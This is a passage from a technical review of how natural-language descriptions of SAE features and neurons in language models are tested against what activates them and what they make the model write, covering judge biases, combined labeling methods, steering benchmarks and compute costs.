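The texts generated for the write vectors barely activated the directions they described. Their best cosine averaged 0.066, about the same as the 0.065 average for the best web match to a random direction. The generator was trained to write activating texts and failed to do so here, but the words were still right. A label can therefore be correct about what a direction makes the model write even if no text written from that label activates the feature. Text written from a label that is wrong about the effect can also activate the feature.

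## Testing a description against the feature's effect

A feature can respond to the right text and still have no visible effect on what the model writes. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for SAE features that represent Portuguese, and many of the features they submitted separated Portuguese from other text well. The researchers then added each feature's direction while the model handled six requests, such as multiplying 17 by 24 and writing a four-line poem. Three agents found the same feature, which made the model answer in fluent Portuguese. The features from four other agents had no such effect on any of the six requests. "Portuguese text" could accurately describe what activates all of these features.

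Descriptions therefore need separate tests for inputs and effects.

### The input test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the description to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. They run all ten through the model under study and record the feature's highest activation on any token in each sentence, because a feature may fire on just one word. The description passes if this value is higher on average for the first five sentences than for the unrelated ones.

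These invented activations show what the rule rewards:

| Fitting sentences | Average | Unrelated sentences | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 7, 0, 4 | 4.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Fail |
| 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 1.2 | Fail |

The first two descriptions get the same result, although the second activated the feature only once, and weakly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no threshold may oversimplify how features behave.

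Results from He and colleagues suggest that the rule is lenient. They also report *generative accuracy*, which measures how reliably texts written from a description trigger the feature. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the default Neuronpedia labels passed the input test 62.7 percent of the time but had a generative accuracy of only 21 percent.

The input test also has no fixed chance level. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so a meaningless description usually produces ten zeros and fails. A neuron typically activates at least slightly on every token, so a meaningless description would pass about half the time. A 70 percent pass rate is therefore much more impressive for SAE features than for neurons.

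### The output test

To test a description against the feature's effect, Gur-Arieh and colleagues use these steps:

1. Take three open-ended prompts: "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:".
2. Have the model continue each one at the feature's four clamp values, which gives 12 texts.
3. Do the same for two other features chosen at random.
4. Give the description and the three sets of texts to a judge, GPT-4o mini, which has to choose one set.

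The description passes if the judge picks the set from the feature it describes. A judge with no useful information would be right one time in three, so pass rates need a correction for guessing. Suppose the judge recognizes the right set for a share k of the features and guesses on the rest. The expected pass rate is then

pass rate = k + (1 − k)/3

Under this simple model, a pass rate of 50 percent corresponds to k = 25 percent, meaning the judge recognizes only one feature in four from its description.

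The other two sets determine how specific a description has to be. If the target's texts are about birdwatching and the others are about contracts and software, the judge could find the right set from "birdwatching", "animals" or even "hobbies".

A score near one third may mean that the descriptions are wrong, or that the texts contain too little evidence for any description to match. He et al. used GPT-5.4 mini to evaluate descriptions from five sources. All five had output scores of 33 to 40 percent in one layer of Gemma 2 27B and 61 to 68 percent in another. Input scores were also lower in the first of these layers, so its features may be harder to describe. Output scores alone can't show whether the problem is with the descriptions or the amplification.

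### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues measure how much more probable a description becomes when a model is given amplified text. They use the base version of Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer because its probabilities are better calibrated. The prompt begins with a few worked examples, such as a passage about the Great Wall of China followed by "Asia". They then add the passage being tested and the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and calculate the probability that the description comes next.

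For a description z, the score is

S = E[log p(z | amplified text) − log p(z | normal text)]

The average covers all the scoring prompts. In practice, Paulo and colleagues generate one normal and one amplified continuation per prompt. With three invented prompts, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Probability of z after normal text | Probability of z after amplified text | Change in log probability |
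|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | +2.30 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.4% | +0.69 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | −0.69 |

The score is 0.77 nats, which means that amplified text makes the description about 2.2 times as probable on a typical prompt. A short, common description such as "numbers" is fairly probable after any text, so the subtraction is needed to count only the increase. However, the formula doesn't correct for length. A long description has more words that can each become more probable, so it is safest to compare descriptions of similar length.

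Any comparison of features, layers or SAEs has to use the same amplification strength. Stronger amplification produces more repetitive text, which can raise the score even if the description is no better, so Paulo and colleagues fix the average KL divergence. When two descriptions of one feature are scored on the same texts, the strength is automatically the same, but a high strength may still favor the description that is closer to a list of words.

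The main results are for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and include two controls. The first uses an untrained SAE with 131,072 random directions to test whether amplifying any direction produces text that is easy to describe. The second uses the real features but shuffles their descriptions to test whether any description becomes more probable after amplified text. The real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both controls, and their advantage over random directions was larger at higher strengths.

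Scores also rose in later layers, presumably because they are closer to the output. But random directions had no describable effect even in late layers, so closeness to the output isn't enough by itself.

Paulo and colleagues compared the intervention scores with a *fuzzing* score for each feature's activation-based description. In fuzzing, a model gets the description and passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The two scores had a slight negative correlation in layer 32, so features whose inputs were harder to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

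This correlation is across features, and each score belongs to a different description of the feature, so it doesn't show that improving a description of a feature's inputs makes it worse at describing effects. The correlation also doesn't hold throughout the model. In early layers, nearly all features have small intervention scores, so little correlation is possible. It is also nearly absent in layer 41, and Paulo and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The result is a good reason not to discard a feature just because its activation-based label scores poorly, but it is weak evidence for any broader rule.

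### Rating the fit on new instructions

Hiramatsu and colleagues filter labels by having GPT-5.4-nano rate, from 0 to 2, how well steered answers to 128 new instructions fit each label. They call the average rating the *alignment score*.

The output test gives one pass or fail per feature, whereas this score averages 128 ratings, so the score is much more informative about an individual feature. Even if half the ratings are 0 and half are 2, the standard error of the average is only about 0.09. That split gives an average of 1, but so do 128 answers that each fit partly. The split suggests that the effect depends on the instruction, while consistent partial fits suggest a weak effect or a vague description, so the full distribution of ratings is worth keeping.

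The main weakness is that the judge rates only the steered answers. A description such as "gives practical advice" would fit many of the model's normal answers too, and could score well for a direction that does nothing. Also rating the unsteered answers would reveal such cases. If the steered answers average 1.6 and the unsteered ones 1.5, the direction has added little.

### Checking the judge against people

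Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini could replace human judges in the output test. Three graduate students did the same task for 100 features, half from Llama 3.1 8B and half from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers then applied the *alternative annotator test*, a published procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators.

This procedure leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining annotators. Because the model is cheaper than a person, it gets an allowance, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues set at 0.15. The *winning rate* is the share of annotators against whom the model succeeds after the allowance. GPT-4o mini succeeded against all three annotators, for a winning rate of 1 (p = 0.03). Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that it outperformed the annotators.

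This result supports using the judge to match texts with descriptions. But all 100 descriptions came from VocabProj, so the check can't show whether the judge treats them and activation-based descriptions equally, which matters for any comparison between the two.

### How much the scores vary by chance

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. A feature's result depends on which two other features they happen to draw, what the model writes and which set the judge chooses. They therefore test thousands of features and use several prompts for each.

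With 80 features and a true pass rate of 50 percent, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.056

or about 5.6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 39 to 61 percent. After the correction for guessing, the estimate that the judge recognizes 25 percent of the features has an interval of roughly 9 to 41 percent. Eighty is the number of neurons that Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so small differences between its individual layers mean very little. Their average for the residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B covers 2,080 features, which reduces the interval to about 2 points on either side.

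Comparisons between two methods are noisier still. If each method is tested on its own sample of 80 features, the standard error of the difference is about 7.9 points, so a gap has to be around 15 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing both methods on the same 80 features reduces the noise. If one description passes and the other fails for 20 percent of the features, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and a gap of about 10 points is enough.

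A single result is weak evidence about a particular feature. Suppose half of a set of descriptions are right, and right ones pass 80 percent of the time while wrong ones pass a third of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a description is right from 50 to only 71 percent. Five independent repetitions with new prompts and new comparison features would give much stronger evidence. A right description would pass at least four of them 74 percent of the time, and a wrong one only 4.5 percent of the time.

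### The bias toward literal words

Testing more features can't correct a bias in the judge's instructions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell the judge to look for the "literal words" of the description, or for its ideas and themes. They add that amplified texts are often noisy but may contain keywords from the description.

This test favors descriptions based on promoted tokens. A VocabProj description often includes some of these tokens, and amplifying the feature makes the model write them, so the judge can match the description to the texts by looking for shared words.

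This often leads to the right choice. For the Gemma feature that VocabProj links to days, weeks and months, the activation-based description is "References to political events and milestones". If amplifying the feature fills the text with mentions of weeks and months, VocabProj's description should be chosen because it correctly predicts the effect.

The bias is harmful when a worse description shares more words with the texts than a better one does. In the earlier example of a feature that makes the model pessimistic, the amplified texts contain "never" and "nobody". The description "negation, with words such as 'never' and 'nobody'" repeats those words. "Expects things to turn out badly" describes the effect better but may not share a single word with the texts. A description can also pass because of a few correct keywords even if the explanation around them is wrong. For example, "Days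 and weeks, probably for planning events" could pass because of its first three words.

A score above chance still means that the description contains information pointing to one set of texts over the other two. These problems probably affect comparisons between VocabProj and TokenChange less, since both produce descriptions from token lists. Literal matches are what matter to someone who mainly wants to know which words a feature will add.

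The bias casts doubt on how much output-side descriptions outscore activation-based ones in the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report results without the instruction about literal words, so we don't know how much that instruction contributed to the difference.

In a second human study, six graduate students rated how well descriptions of 100 Gemma features captured their inputs and effects. VocabProj still did better than the activation-based method on effects, which is somewhat reassuring, but it did slightly worse than the researchers had expected from the automated test. The judge's bias toward literal words could explain the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest instead that people find it hard to notice subtle changes across many texts. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

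The input test has a similar bias in the opposite direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell Gemini to interpret the description literally and use words from it when writing sentences that fit the description. This instruction helps activation-based descriptions because they tend to contain words that activate the feature.

Intervention scoring probably has the bias too, even without an instruction. Language models are more likely to write a word that has just appeared, so any description that shares words with the amplified text becomes more probable.

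One way to measure the bias is to paraphrase every description so that it shares no important words with the token list or the amplified texts. "Buying and purchasing" could become "acquiring goods for money". If the gap between two methods disappears after paraphrasing, it came largely from shared words. The judge's instructions should also omit the reference to literal words.

### Controls to run

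The test is much harder when the comparison features are similar to the target than when they are random. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding similar features by the cosine similarity between decoder directions and using their activating text to test whether a description is too broad. For the output test, a researcher could likewise pick the two comparison features from the target's nearest neighbors and amplify all three to the same KL divergence. If the target promotes the names of songbirds and a neighbor promotes those of birds of prey, the description "birds" would not distinguish them.

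Some similar features may have practically the same effect, so no accurate description could separate them. It is therefore best to report scores for both random and similar comparison features. To find out what score is achievable, a researcher can replace the description with a few new texts generated by amplifying the same feature. If the judge can't match these texts to the right set, a written description is unlikely to do better.

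He et al. check for vague descriptions without generating text, which takes less compute. They look for collisions, where features have very similar descriptions but directions that are far apart. On 2,000 features from a Llama SAE, their collision measure was 15.9 percent for the default Neuronpedia labels and 3.7 percent for their own. The check can show that descriptions are distinct, but not that they are correct.

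Shuffling descriptions between features has a different use in each test. In the output test, a description from an unrelated feature should pass a third of the time, and a different rate suggests a mistake, such as always listing the target's texts first. In the input test, the chance level is unknown and shuffling measures it, which is especially useful for neurons. For intervention and alignment scores, shuffling reveals descriptions that fit almost any amplified text. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* uses a related control, steering with a randomly chosen SAE feature instead of the one being described.

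The prompts for scoring should be new, as in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues and by Hiramatsu and colleagues, and they should also differ in kind. Openings such as "I think" and "We" encourage opinions and announcements, so they may not reveal the effect of a feature that matters mainly in code or arithmetic.

Using a judge other than the model that wrote the description also helps. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the VocabProj descriptions, and Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for both explaining and scoring. A model may give high scores to descriptions that reflect its own associations, so a description is more trustworthy if it also passes with an unrelated judge.

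## Accuracy against activation-based descriptions, alone and combined

Activation-based descriptions are much better than output-side ones at predicting what triggers a feature. Output-side descriptions are usually better at predicting a feature's effects, but by smaller margins, and for some kinds of features they have no advantage. Most of the evidence comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who tested both kinds of description and several combinations of them on the input and output tests.

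### Each method on its own

The comparison covers seven sets of features. Six contain SAE features from the residual stream and the feed-forward layers of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and the seventh contains ordinary neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers sampled 2,080 residual-stream features in Gemma and 2,560 neurons. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest samples of about 1,100 to 2,000 for each of the other sets.

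The MaxAct descriptions of the SAE features are labels that Neuronpedia had already published. To check whether these were a fair substitute for newly written labels, the researchers had GPT-4o mini label 360 features from each model, using the five sentences that activated each feature most. The new labels passed the input test 48 percent of the time and Neuronpedia's 46 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

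The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend 1.4 to 2.9 points on either side. Guessing would score 33.3 percent on the output test.

| Features | Input: MaxAct | Input: VocabProj | Input: TokenChange | Output: MaxAct | Output: VocabProj | Output: TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
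| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

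For the neurons, the researchers also scored labels from Transluce, a research lab that writes several candidates per neuron and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. These labels, which the researchers call MaxAct++, passed the input test 89.8 percent of the time and the output test 39 percent, so selecting labels this way helped mainly on the input test.

On the input test, MaxAct scores highest in every row, by 6.5 to 36 points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that each kind of method does best on its own test, often by margins of up to 15 to 30 points, but only the input test has margins that large. On the output test, the largest lead for an output-side method is 8.9 points, for VocabProj on neurons.

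They also state that the output-side methods score higher than MaxAct on the output test for all models and feature types, but in their table MaxAct scores higher in four of the 14 comparisons on that test. Three of these differences are small. MaxAct is slightly ahead of both output-side methods on GPT-2's residual-stream features, and 1.4 points ahead of VocabProj on Llama's feed-forward features. The largest difference is on Llama's residual-stream features, where MaxAct beats VocabProj by 7.6 points.

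If we treat the scores in each comparison as independent, seven of the 14 differences are too large to attribute to chance. Six of these favor the output-side method and one favors MaxAct. A paired analysis of the same features might show whether some of the other seven differences are real.

The Llama residual-stream result is probably due at least partly to VocabProj's trouble with early layers. TokenChange scores 7.8 points higher than VocabProj there, the widest gap between the two methods in any row, and Liu and Deng found almost no coherent token lists in Llama's first layers. But TokenChange still only ties with MaxAct, so using a better output-side method doesn't restore the advantage. For these features, the activating text already seems to be a good guide to their effect on output.

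Correcting for guessing implies that the judge recognizes 24 percent of Gemma's residual-stream features from a MaxAct description and 35 percent from a VocabProj description. For the neurons, the figures are 5 and 19 percent. For Gemma's feed-forward features, they are 3 and 6 percent, and TokenChange reaches 10 percent. MaxAct descriptions of those neurons and feed-forward features thus contain almost no usable information about effects, but the output-side descriptions also fail for most of them.

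The judge's bias toward literal words may also account for some of the output-side leads.

### Combining the methods

A feature has both triggers and effects, so an obvious remedy is to use all the evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this in two main ways:

- **Pooling.** The explainer gets the raw evidence together: the top activating sentences, with an activation value for each token, and the tokens from VocabProj, TokenChange or both. It writes one or two sentences about what triggers the feature and what the feature then does. In the prompt's worked example, a neuron responds to present-tense verbs ending in "ing" and promotes words about movement toward something.
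- **Joining.** The explainer writes a separate description for each method, and the researchers place the finished descriptions one after another.

They also had a model summarize the finished descriptions, but the summaries did worse. The next table shows pass rates averaged over the seven feature sets, with each set weighted equally.

| Description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 51.9 | 45.8 |
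| VocabProj | 30.1 | 47.6 |
| TokenChange | 31.3 | 49.1 |
| Pooled: MaxAct and VocabProj | 60.0 | 47.3 |
| Pooled: MaxAct and TokenChange | 60.5 | 50.6 |
| Pooled: VocabProj and TokenChange | 32.8 | 51.0 |
| Pooled: all three | 59.7 | 51.8 |
| Joined: all three | 44.1 | 53.8 |

Adding promoted tokens to the activating sentences made descriptions better at predicting *inputs*, which is perhaps the most surprising result. The average input score rose by about 8 points, and the score rose in all seven sets. This is probably because the sentences fit several patterns and the tokens help the explainer choose among them. If five sentences all mention hospitals, money and waiting, a token list full of "queue" and "delay" points to waiting.

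But some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the tokens. The pooled descriptions come from a different prompt, which asks for both sides of the feature and allows two sentences. Running that prompt with only the activating sentences would separate its effect from that of the tokens.

The choice of partner for MaxAct matters more on the output test. Pooling it with VocabProj averages 47.3, slightly below VocabProj alone, while pooling it with TokenChange averages 50.6. Adding VocabProj to MaxAct and TokenChange raises the output score by only about a point and slightly lowers the input score. Someone who already has activating sentences can therefore get most of the benefit by adding TokenChange.

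Pooling VocabProj and TokenChange requires no activating text, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest the pair as an efficient substitute for MaxAct. They note that it is only 3.5 points behind MaxAct on the input test for Gemma's residual-stream features. That is the smallest of the seven gaps, which reach 33.8 points for Llama's feed-forward features. The pair is a reasonable substitute for describing how a feature affects output, but usually a poor one for describing what activates it.

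### Why pooling and joining have different strengths

The scores for all three methods combined show a consistent split:

| Features | Input: pooled | Input: joined | Output: pooled | Output: joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 66.6 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | 55.7 | 31.6 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 36.0 | 28.5 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
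| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | 62.7 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 86.2 | 84.9 | 41.8 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 60.4 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 50.2 | 24.4 | 37.1 | 37.2 |

Pooling does better than joining on the input test in every row. Joining does better on the output test in all but one row, although the differences are small. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say joining is consistently the best approach for outputs, but it has the top score in only four sets. On the neurons, for example, VocabProj alone scores 45.8, more than any combination.

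They suggest that the split comes from the format of the descriptions. A longer, more informative description gives Gemini a better chance of writing a sentence with at least one activating token, while a concise description is easier for a judge to match to generated text.

This explanation seems to have the lengths backwards. A joined description consists of three descriptions, so it is almost certainly longer than a pooled one, for which the prompt specifies one or two sentences. If length helped on the input test and hurt on the output test, joined descriptions should do better on the input test and pooled ones on the output test, but the results are nearly the reverse.

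*Dilution* fits the input scores better. Two of the three parts of a joined description come from output-side evidence, so when Gemini writes five sentences to fit the whole description, some will probably follow those two parts and fail to activate the feature. If so, input scores should fall most where output-side descriptions are worst at predicting activation.

Adding output-side descriptions to an activation-based one can make it much worse at predicting activation. In the three sets of feed-forward SAE features, VocabProj and TokenChange score 28 to 36 points below MaxAct on the input test, and the combined descriptions score 15 to 19 points below MaxAct alone. In the other four sets, VocabProj and TokenChange are at most 21 points behind, and the combined descriptions are never more than 2 points below MaxAct alone.

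On the output test, the extra parts are harmless or helpful, because the judge needs only one of them to match. A joined description keeps every keyword from the VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions, while a pooled one has to leave some out. The instruction to look for literal words would add to this advantage. Joining three MaxAct descriptions of the same feature, each written from different sentences, would test this idea. If length alone explained the results, this would change the scores about as much as joining descriptions from three different methods.

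The practical solution is to separately label what activates the feature and what it promotes, as in "responds to business rivalry; promotes 'war'". Readers can then use the first part to find activating text and the second to plan steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' evaluation of joined descriptions doesn't test this format, because Gemini and the judge aren't told which part to use.

### Human ratings

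The graduate students who rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features also rated the pooled descriptions, which did best on both inputs and effects. MaxAct beat VocabProj on inputs but lost to it on effects.

The agreement with the automated tests matters most for the pooled descriptions, since it suggests that their advantage doesn't depend entirely on how a language model reads keywords. The input ratings are weaker evidence because, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, the raters may have compared the MaxAct descriptions with the same activating text that the explainer used to write them. The pooled descriptions may have benefited in the same way, since they also use activating sentences.

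### How the two descriptions of a feature relate

To see why combining helps, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of another 100 Gemma features, half from the residual stream and half from feed-forward layers. They sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Relation | Share | MaxAct description, shortened | VocabProj description, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, especially horror, drama and fantasy | Genres in storytelling or media, especially drama, horror and suspense |
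| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable locations, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

*Composition* means that the descriptions cover different aspects that make sense together, as with the "election year" feature. *Abstraction* means that the promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating examples do. Together, these cases make up 46 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the second description adds breadth in the composition cases and accuracy in the abstraction cases.

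The example of abstraction is odd, because birdwatching is narrower than birds and wildlife. The example in the last group may not show two unrelated sides either, since its VocabProj description may reflect little more than the word "general", and its MaxAct description is vague enough to fit a large share of text. Some pairs may therefore look unrelated because one description is bad.

The selection of descriptions probably pushes the 13 percent in the other direction, because the researchers considered only descriptions that passed both the input and the output test. A VocabProj description that passes the input test names something that tends to activate the feature, so it is likely to be somewhat related to the activating text. Only 21 percent of VocabProj descriptions for Gemma's feed-forward features pass that test, and unrelated sides should be most common among those that fail.

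Liu and colleagues made their own selection of Gemma features and found no supported connection in about 7 percent of them. The 13 percent result is based on 100 features, which gives it a margin of error of about 7 points. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither is a good estimate for a whole dictionary.

### Promoted tokens in public labels

Explainers used in practice already combine the two kinds of evidence to some extent. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI described an explainer prompt that lists the tokens a feature promotes. These tokens are computed from the decoder direction and the unembedding, as in VocabProj. EleutherAI considered them useful for making explanations more precise.

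Neuronpedia later adopted similar methods, on the grounds that the top promoted tokens often indicate both what a feature is about and what it predicts will come next. Its labels carry the name of the method that produced them:

- Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* gives the explainer 24 tokens of text around each peak activation, the most activating token and the ten most promoted tokens. It is an attempt to replicate a method that Anthropic used for its own features.
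- Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* is the older OpenAI procedure, to which the site added promoted tokens in May 2025. It also asks the explainer to be more concise and leave out openings such as "phrases related to".
- Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* uses fewer instructions and examples and relies more on the ability of the explainer, for which the site recommends Gemini 2.0 Flash or better.
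- Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* gives the explainer activating text but no promoted tokens.

In 2026, a Neuronpedia page for a Gemma 2 2B feature still had a label, "explains", from the last method, *np_max-act*. A Neuronpedia label can therefore be either purely activation-based or combined. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison used purely activation-based labels, but a newer study that uses Neuronpedia labels as its activation-based baseline should check the method name for each feature.

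Using promoted tokens also doesn't guarantee an informative label. For example, the *np_acts-logits-general* method gave one feature of Llama 3.3 70B the label "types of things" on Neuronpedia.

Among Gur-Arieh and colleagues' methods, pooling MaxAct with VocabProj is the closest match to *np_max-act-logits*. On average, that combination scored 8 points higher than MaxAct on the input test but only 1.5 points higher on the output test, the smallest output gain of any combination. The prompts, token lists and explainers differ, so these results don't measure Neuronpedia's labels, but they suggest that adding ten promoted tokens to a prompt full of activating text mainly improves how well labels describe what activates a feature. Replacing those tokens with a TokenChange list would be a simple experiment.

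### Labelers who could steer

An explainer given a fixed prompt sees only the evidence that the prompt's designer chose. In a late-2025 project for the mentoring program SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne instead built an agent that could investigate a feature itself.

They first read the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling library, gave to the first 50 features of a layer-20 SAE in Gemma 2 2B. In the setup they tested, Delphi doesn't use the tokens a feature promotes. Nineteen labels failed their criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described an input pattern when the feature was about the next token, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

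The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could look up promoted tokens, amplify or suppress the feature during generation, and write test sentences to try to refute its own hypothesis. Human interpretability experts also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia's tools for testing prompts and steering. The comparison covered 27 features.

| Labeler | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
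| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne summarize these results as 58 percent for the humans, 82 for the agent and 84 for Delphi. This exaggerates the humans' deficit, because the 58 is their detection score and the other two figures are averages over three measures. The humans' average is 67.6, which is still much lower, and they had the best label for only one feature, compared with 13 each for the agent and Delphi.

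The scores measure how well a label predicts which text activates a feature, not how well it describes the feature's effects, so they don't show that being able to steer makes people worse at labeling. For one feature, the human label was that it anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55 percent on detection, while Delphi's description of the input pattern scored 85.5 percent. A grader would have to predict the next token before it could apply the human label, as with the reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues describe.

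The human labels also lost points for thoroughness. For another feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5 percent. The human label added "thus far" and "to date", explained which word activates the feature in each phrase, and scored 59 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that such labels are more accurate because they cover weaker activations, which make up over 98 percent of the total, but that the qualifications confuse the grader. This is plausible, although the researchers themselves set the criteria by which they judged the human labels better.

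The scoring also affected how the agent worked. It rarely steered, since steering results didn't improve its score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times for a gain of about 2 percent. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three labelers may be near a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description. The best scores fall as features become more diffuse. The best label averaged 91.6 percent for features where a single token accounts for at least half of the total activation, and 76.7 percent for features where no token accounts for as much as a tenth, but each group has only five features. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and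 the agent, so neither of those two can have reached the ceiling.

The study therefore does not test whether steering helps with labeling. A good start would be to run an output test on the existing labels for the 27 features, especially for the output features, which Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate make up about 15 percent of those they examined.

### Choosing features by activation and then steering

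A person who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept and looks for a matching feature. *SAEScientist-Bench* measures how well activation evidence works for this. Ten AI agents each searched dictionaries of 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B for the best match to each of 20 concepts. They could write texts and see which features activated, but they couldn't steer the model during the search.

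The activation score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), where AUROC measures how well activations separate texts about the concept from control texts. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.9, close to the 98.9 for expert-chosen features. The steering score measures how much steering increases the relevance of the model's answers to the concept, compared with the better of two controls (no steering and steering with a random direction). A judge rates relevance from 0 to 4, and the benchmark converts the gain to a 100-point scale. The best agent scored 31.5, a gain of about 1.3 points on the judge's scale, and the expert-chosen features scored 57.8, a gain of about 2.3.

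Activation evidence was nearly enough to find features that respond to a concept, but the features it found had only about half the steering effect of the experts' choices. The comparison isn't completely even. Some of the experts' features come from Neuronpedia's ready-made steering examples, so people already knew they worked. The experts' features also kept a preset strength, while the benchmark calibrated the strength for the agents' features.

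Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from activation-based labels. They use posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag each post by topic. For each SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B Instruct, they calculate the share of tokens in a post on which it activates. The feature counts as present in the post if that share is above a threshold. They then measure how well its presence matches each tag:

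F = 2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with both the tag and the feature, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the tag. The weight w depends on how common the tag is, which makes scores for rare and common tags comparable. With the settings used, w is about 10 for a tag on 1 percent of posts.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature is present in 60 of those 100 posts and 5 others. Its score is 120 / (120 + 50 + 40), or about 0.57. If it were present in 50 other posts instead of 5, the score would fall to 0.18. The measure thus strongly favors features that respond to almost nothing but the topic.

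Jørgensen and Hansen drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and drop features that do badly on the *output score*, a published estimate of steering ability. They keep the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. They evaluate with AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge rates steered answers for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept.

Features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, but not as well as prompting the model. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels did much worse. One successful feature was labeled "alcohol". When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model steered with this feature gave the right answer and then warned about excessive drinking.

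Leaving out the output score, the one part of the pipeline that uses evidence about effects, reduced performance only modestly. This is evidence that an activation-based label can predict a feature's effect. The result also held in layer 17, which was not used to tune the method.

However, the method selects features as well as labeling them. The fifty pairs come from a dictionary of 131,000 features, are unusually clean, and all concern recognizable topics, where triggers and effects are most likely to match. Even with their original Neuronpedia labels, the selected features steered better than random ones, so part of the improvement comes from the choice of feature. The researchers also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, and they couldn't get good steering from the SAEs they tried on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

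Jørgensen and Hansen's results on selected features are compatible with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' scores on random samples, where MaxAct was above chance for Gemma's residual-stream features. Someone who needs a feature for a common topic can probably find one from activations alone and confirm it by steering, but there is no such choice when the task is to describe a particular feature. Jørgensen and Hansen also don't test whether a VocabProj or TokenChange label would predict the effects of their selected features even better.

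## What each method costs

Labeling features requires running the studied model, storing and retrieving its activations, and calling the explainer. Published comparisons of activation-based and output-side methods mostly cover only the cost of running the studied model, although calling the explainer is often the largest cost.

### The published compute estimates

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate how many FLOPs (single additions or multiplications) it takes to describe every feed-forward neuron in three Gemma 2 models. For MaxAct, they count one pass over 3.2 million tokens, the size of Neuronpedia's sample.

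| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
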